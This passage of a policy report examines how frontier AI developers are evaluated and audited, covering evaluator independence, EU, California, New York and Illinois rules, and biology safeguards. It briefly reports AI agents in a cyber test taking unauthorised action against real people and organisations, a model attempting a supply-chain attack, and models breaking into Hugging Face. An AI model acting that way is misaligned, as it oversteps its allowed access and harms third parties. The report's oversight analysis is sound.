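SecureBio also shows developers its reports in advance so they can point out confidential business information. It does not let them remove unfavourable results, and it states whether any redactions affect its conclusions. These terms protect readers better than the ones METR accepted, but SecureBio was reporting test scores, which are easier to publish than a company's internal research data.

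### Gaps in the standard

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that AEF-1's employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the evaluation. The question leaves out people who have just quit, recently finished consulting for the company, or are discussing a job with it. METR could still correctly answer "No" even though one member of its team was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Scientific journals usually ask about earlier years as well. *PNAS*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

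AEF-1 also has a general requirement that evaluators disclose relevant conflicts. This can work, since Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own list of disclosures, but it depends on the evaluator recognising a conflict and mentioning it. Adding questions about past employment and current job offers would be a simple improvement, as would having an outsider check the completed checklist, which evaluators now fill in themselves.

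Another gap is that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a company's competitors from controlling its evaluator, although it bars the company itself from doing so. In November 2026, OpenAI named the research company Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire's work.

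The hardest problem is that an evaluator who embarrasses a developer may not be invited to test the next model, and no disclosure form can remove that fear. SecureBio's record with OpenAI is mildly reassuring. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best products refused more than 90%. OpenAI later gave SecureBio access to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the public can't see criticisms that an evaluator softened or decided not to make.

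Changing who pays evaluators would solve only part of the problem. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, so that no evaluator depended on a single company for money. But each company would still decide who could test its unreleased models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* criticizes letting companies choose their own outside assessors and proposes a central body to handle accreditation and funding. That body would help more if it could also assign evaluators and if developers had to give them access, probably by law.

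### Why developers limit access

Developers limit access mainly for reasons of security, secrecy and speed. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents several of the largest developers, accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add expertise, but recommends them "where appropriate" and wants them to be secure.

Giving outside evaluators access to an unsafeguarded model creates security risks. Terrorists and thieves would want this version most, and each additional person with access has an account that could be stolen. Evaluators can also lose control of a test. In 2026, the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a *supply-chain attack* (tampering with software that other people rely on).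 The institute has since tightened the security of its testing systems.

But developers have had similar failures, such as when one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Both incidents are reasons to isolate dangerous tests properly, whoever runs them, but not particularly to exclude outsiders. A company can also let evaluators work on its computers so that the model's files stay in-house.

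Evaluators made a more ambitious proposal in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. They want companies to host evaluators internally and give them the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, with exceptions for customers' private data. They also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board and to be protected from company punishment for unflattering conclusions.

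Secrecy is harder to settle because some secrets protect the public. A full account of how a biology filter fails would help attackers, and SecureBio withholds hazardous details on its own initiative. Commercial and safety reasons for secrecy can overlap. Anthropic justified its redactions by saying the evidence could speed up other developers, which is a commercial interest and arguably also a safety concern. Under the letter's terms, a company could redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety, and only for a limited time. Those terms might have allowed many of the same redactions in METR's report, but Anthropic would eventually have had to lift them. A second evaluator with access to the redacted evidence could check METR's interpretation without making the evidence public.

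The need to release a model quickly is the weakest reason for excluding outside evaluators entirely. SecureBio found a serious weakness within four days, and OpenAI supplied an updated version a week later. Testing with sustained attacks takes longer, and a company that waits for it may lose customers to a rival. The company can avoid much of the delay by giving evaluators access while the model is still in training, but they must then repeat their main tests on the final version.

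Evaluators inside the company could follow a model through these stages without negotiating access each time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access in advance, with a process for requesting more when evaluators find something unexpected. It also warns that too much company control over evaluators' notes could undermine their independence, and suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to the company. However, each new team has to learn how the company's systems work before it can find much wrong with them.

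## Audits and legal duties

An evaluator tests a model or its safeguards, while an auditor checks whether a developer's claims are true and whether it followed its own rules and the law. Auditors are needed to find gaps like the one at Anthropic, where biology filters were off on contractors' platforms and an evaluator could not have learned this from the public product.

Developers mostly decide whether to be audited, but Illinois will require annual audits of the largest ones starting in 2028. Regulators in the European Union can already demand documents and access to models.

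### What an auditor would inspect

Evaluators and auditors need different evidence, even for the same claim.

| Developer's claim | What an evaluator can do | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Filters block dangerous biology requests | Attack the filters | Check the records of every platform to see whether the filters were on |
| The safeguards met the company's thresholds | Repeat some of the tests | Check that staff set the thresholds before seeing the results, and look for failed tests the company left out |
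| Staff ban dangerous users quickly | Misuse the product from planted accounts | Trace a random sample of bans back to the first alert |
| Leadership considered internal objections | Nothing | Read the written advice and interview the people who gave it |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits in which auditors have deep access to non-public information. Most outside assessments today rely on what companies publish and the products they sell. The auditors would examine the whole organisation and keep checking it over time, rather than assess one model shortly before release.

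The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much readers must take on trust. At the lowest level, readers must assume that the company was honest with the auditors. At the highest, the auditors would collect enough evidence themselves to catch a company trying to deceive them. For example, a finding that "the filters ran on every platform" is much weaker if the company supplied the list of platforms than if the auditors compiled it from server and billing records. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

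A *compliance review* is a narrower audit that checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. At OpenAI, for instance, a reviewer could check whether the Safeguards Report covered every plausible route to severe harm. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised a roughly annual review of its main procedural commitments.

AI developers already undergo some audits, mainly of information security. OpenAI lists SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification, two standard checks on how a company protects its systems and data. These checks are relevant to preventing model theft, but they don't cover refusals, bans or the decision to release. METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private statements is probably the closest published example of a safety audit, although it concerned AI research, not biological misuse.

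### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes how to meet those duties, but states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Developers that don't sign it have to show compliance some other way.

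Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue has signed the code and plans to release a model in February 2027. Without safeguards, the model can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen, which puts it at the middle biological level. The public version has refusals and classifiers. A few hundred vetted laboratories will get a version with fewer restrictions.

The company must first write down its risk acceptance criteria, which are the rules it will use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the code's four listed risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that this model has not reached. OpenAI's lack of tiers for manipulation is hard to reconcile with this requirement. The company must also explain why applying the tiers would keep the risk acceptable. The code sets no maximum risk, so the company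 chooses its own limit and defends it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

The company then has to add a safety margin to allow for error. Its testers may have missed some of the model's ability, the model may improve after release, and attackers may get around the safeguards. If the threshold on a test is 0.60 and better tools might add 0.08 to the score, the company could treat any score of 0.52 or more as a crossing. GPT-6 Astra's 0.528 on OpenAI's viral-shell test would have counted as a crossing under that rule. The code doesn't prescribe a size for the margin. OpenAI gives no number for its own, but gives the example of treating a model as over a threshold when the company can't rule that out.

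Independent evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The company may skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. It may also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, it must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

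The first exception could let through a problem like the missing refusals that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra, because a developer relying on capability scores might in good faith have called that model similarly safe. OpenAI's public summary of its EU framework is also looser than the code. It says only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts, although OpenAI did bring in SecureBio.

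The company may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back, and then assess the risks again. By the release date, it gives the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are, and what foreseeable events would undermine the argument. For the imagined model, one such event would be a universal jailbreak that doesn't reduce the quality of the model's answers.

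If something undermines the argument, the company has to reassess the risk and update the report. For its most capable models, it also considers every six months whether an update is due. OpenAI won't consider one necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model still counts as similarly safe or safer. The first exception doesn't suit a model that depends on its safeguards, because a new jailbreak can raise the risk without changing the model's capabilities. The separate duty to update after a serious change has to cover that case.

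### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business news service Yicai. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

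The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. No fine or forced withdrawal of a general-purpose model appears to have become public by early December.

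Staffing may limit what the office can verify. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks to examine one question at one company. At that rate, the unit could run about 14 such reviews at a time if it did nothing else.

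SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop biological threat evaluations for the office, as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. With its own tests, the office would depend less on those that developers choose. It also needs to learn about problems in time. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had heard about it from a company blog post.

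### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on developers publishing safety information instead of a regulator approving their models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

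This law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, so it is relevant to the imagined model. It excludes information that anyone can find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer can't leave a danger out of its assessment just because a rival's chatbot provides similar information.

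The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law drops the ban and closely follows California's. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

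Accounts of New York's maximum penalties differ. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and the legislative tracker BillTrack50 both list $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists $1 million per violation, which is about 26 minutes of revenue for the imagined company.

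Neither state requires an outside check. A developer must describe how it uses third parties and disclose how much they were involved, but it could comply by disclosing that they weren't involved at all.

Both states can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but it also gives developers a reason to make them vague. A developer that promises to "sufficiently minimize" risk has much more room to argue that it kept its promise than one that commits to a specific number.

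### One model under three sets of rules

For the imagined model, the three regimes would require the following.

| | EU code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must show | Why the biological risk is acceptable, with tiers and safety margins | Its framework, and a summary of its risk assessment and results | Much the same as in California |
| Who receives it | The AI Office gets the full report, and the public may get a summary | The public, with redactions allowed | The public, with redactions allowed |
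| When | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the office accepts an interim report | By release | By release |
| Outside evaluation of the model | Required, with two exceptions | Optional | Optional |
| Someone finds a universal jailbreak, but nobody is hurt | Updated report if the jailbreak undermines the case for release | No incident report | No incident report |
| Thieves copy the model, but nobody is hurt | Report to the AI Office within 5 days | No incident report | No incident report |
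| An attack planned with the model kills 100 people | Report to the AI Office within 10 days | Report to the state within 15 days | Report to the state within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $600 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations by most accounts |

The American states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

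The EU code and the state laws differ most on safeguards that fail before anyone is harmed. Under the code, developers would report to the EU a universal jailbreak or a theft that undermined the case for release, although the code sets no fixed number of days for reporting the jailbreak. Under the state laws, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, and a jailbreak only if it leads to catastrophic harm, though a model that deceives its developer can qualify earlier. A report made after the harm can help with the emergency response but comes too late for the developer to prevent that harm by repairing the safeguards.

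### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Illinois enacted a similar law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, it requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to verification.

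The auditor must have demonstrated competence and access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor then reports whether the developer "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted version within 30 days of receiving the report.

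Three features weaken the audit. The developer chooses the auditor and can forbid the auditor from taking notes or copying documents, which makes findings harder to support later. The state is entitled only to a redacted report, even on request. And the auditor checks compliance with the law and the developer's own framework but does not have to judge whether that framework is strict enough, so a company with a lax framework could pass by following it.

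### Whether the state laws will last

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but a court or Congress could.

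In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating AI model development. It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). For the big developers, more frequent federal audits would therefore replace a state audit. House Democrats opposed the draft within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

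In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026.

Illinois lets a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules include equivalent independent audits. The voluntary federal review of new models that Trump set up in June does not seem to qualify.

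### GovAI's recommendations for biology

The EU has the most demanding rules of the three regimes, yet its regulators may struggle to judge a developer's assessment of biological risks. GovAI found in October 2026 that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report these risks.

This makes it hard for the AI Office to compare companies' results. GPT-6 Astra was scored on virology questions, while experts rated Claude Mythos 5.1, so nobody can tell from these results which model would help an attacker more. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting biological uplift. Such a format would at least show when two companies had used different baselines or kinds of participants, although it could not make a quiz score comparable to an expert's rating.

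GovAI's other two findings were the gaps in evaluating trusted access and in seeing what companies do after release. In the imagined company's case, regulators might receive a thorough report on the public chatbot and very little on the version that the vetted laboratories use. Four more of GovAI's priorities address these gaps:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access directly
- set up processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release
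- report how well safeguards perform and how well they resist biological misuse
- link each capability threshold to a named response

A framework would help an auditor most by specifying the safeguards required at each risk level. If it links the middle level of biological risk to particular filters, access rules and response times, for example, an auditor can check whether each was in place. A requirement for "appropriate safeguards" is too vague to check this way.

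Some of the recommendations depend on the AI Office issuing guidance or revising the code. GovAI belongs to the consortium that is building the office's biological evaluations, so it has a stake in how they develop. That stake doesn't weaken the point about comparability, which anyone can confirm by reading two developers' reports.

### Should audits be compulsory?

Publication alone leaves readers dependent on the developer's own account. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Audits fit that approach well because lawmakers only have to require that someone check what the company has published, without choosing a filter or a test score. It also matters that audits are compulsory, because companies with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

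Opponents of the Illinois law said it would harm innovation and pick winners (Reed, 2026), but these objections are less serious than the practical ones. The $500 million revenue threshold partly answers them because it exempts small companies, and an annual audit is a minor cost for companies above it.

Few people could do these audits. Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence. The EU has the same shortage, and failing to find a qualified evaluator is one of the two grounds there for going without one. Illinois has no such exception, but the maximum fine for skipping the first audit is $1 million, and a thorough audit could cost more than that. The delay until 2028 gives audit firms time to hire and train people, which they have reason to do because the market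 is guaranteed.

Capture is harder to prevent, because auditors, like evaluators, may go easy on a company they hope to work with again. Illinois bans financial ties between auditors and developers, but it neither requires developers to change auditors periodically nor lets the state assign them. Either measure would help, though changing auditors is difficult when few firms are qualified.

Delay is less of a problem for an annual audit than for testing before release, because the developer can sell its models while the auditor works. But the findings arrive late. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and the imagined model, released in February 2027, might be obsolete before Illinois's first audits begin. Annual audits are therefore better suited to checking practices that persist from one model to the next, such as how a company keeps records, handles alerts and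 makes decisions.

False assurance is the best reason for caution. A customer who hears that a developer passed its audit may conclude that the model is safe, when the auditor found only that the company had followed its own rules. Even that finding can be wrong if the auditor checked only some of the places where the model runs. If a model runs on 12 platforms and the filters are off on one, an auditor who inspects four at random has a one in three chance of finding the gap. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective, so auditors also have no settled standard to apply in biology.

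Compulsory audits are worth having for questions of fact, such as whether the filters were on everywhere, whether the company left out bad results, and whether its public and private risk estimates agree. An auditor can answer these without a mature science of biological risk, and outsiders currently have to take the developer's word for most of the answers. It is too early to ask auditors to certify that the remaining risk is acceptable, because until regulators set a limit, auditors could only compare the risk with the developer's own limit.
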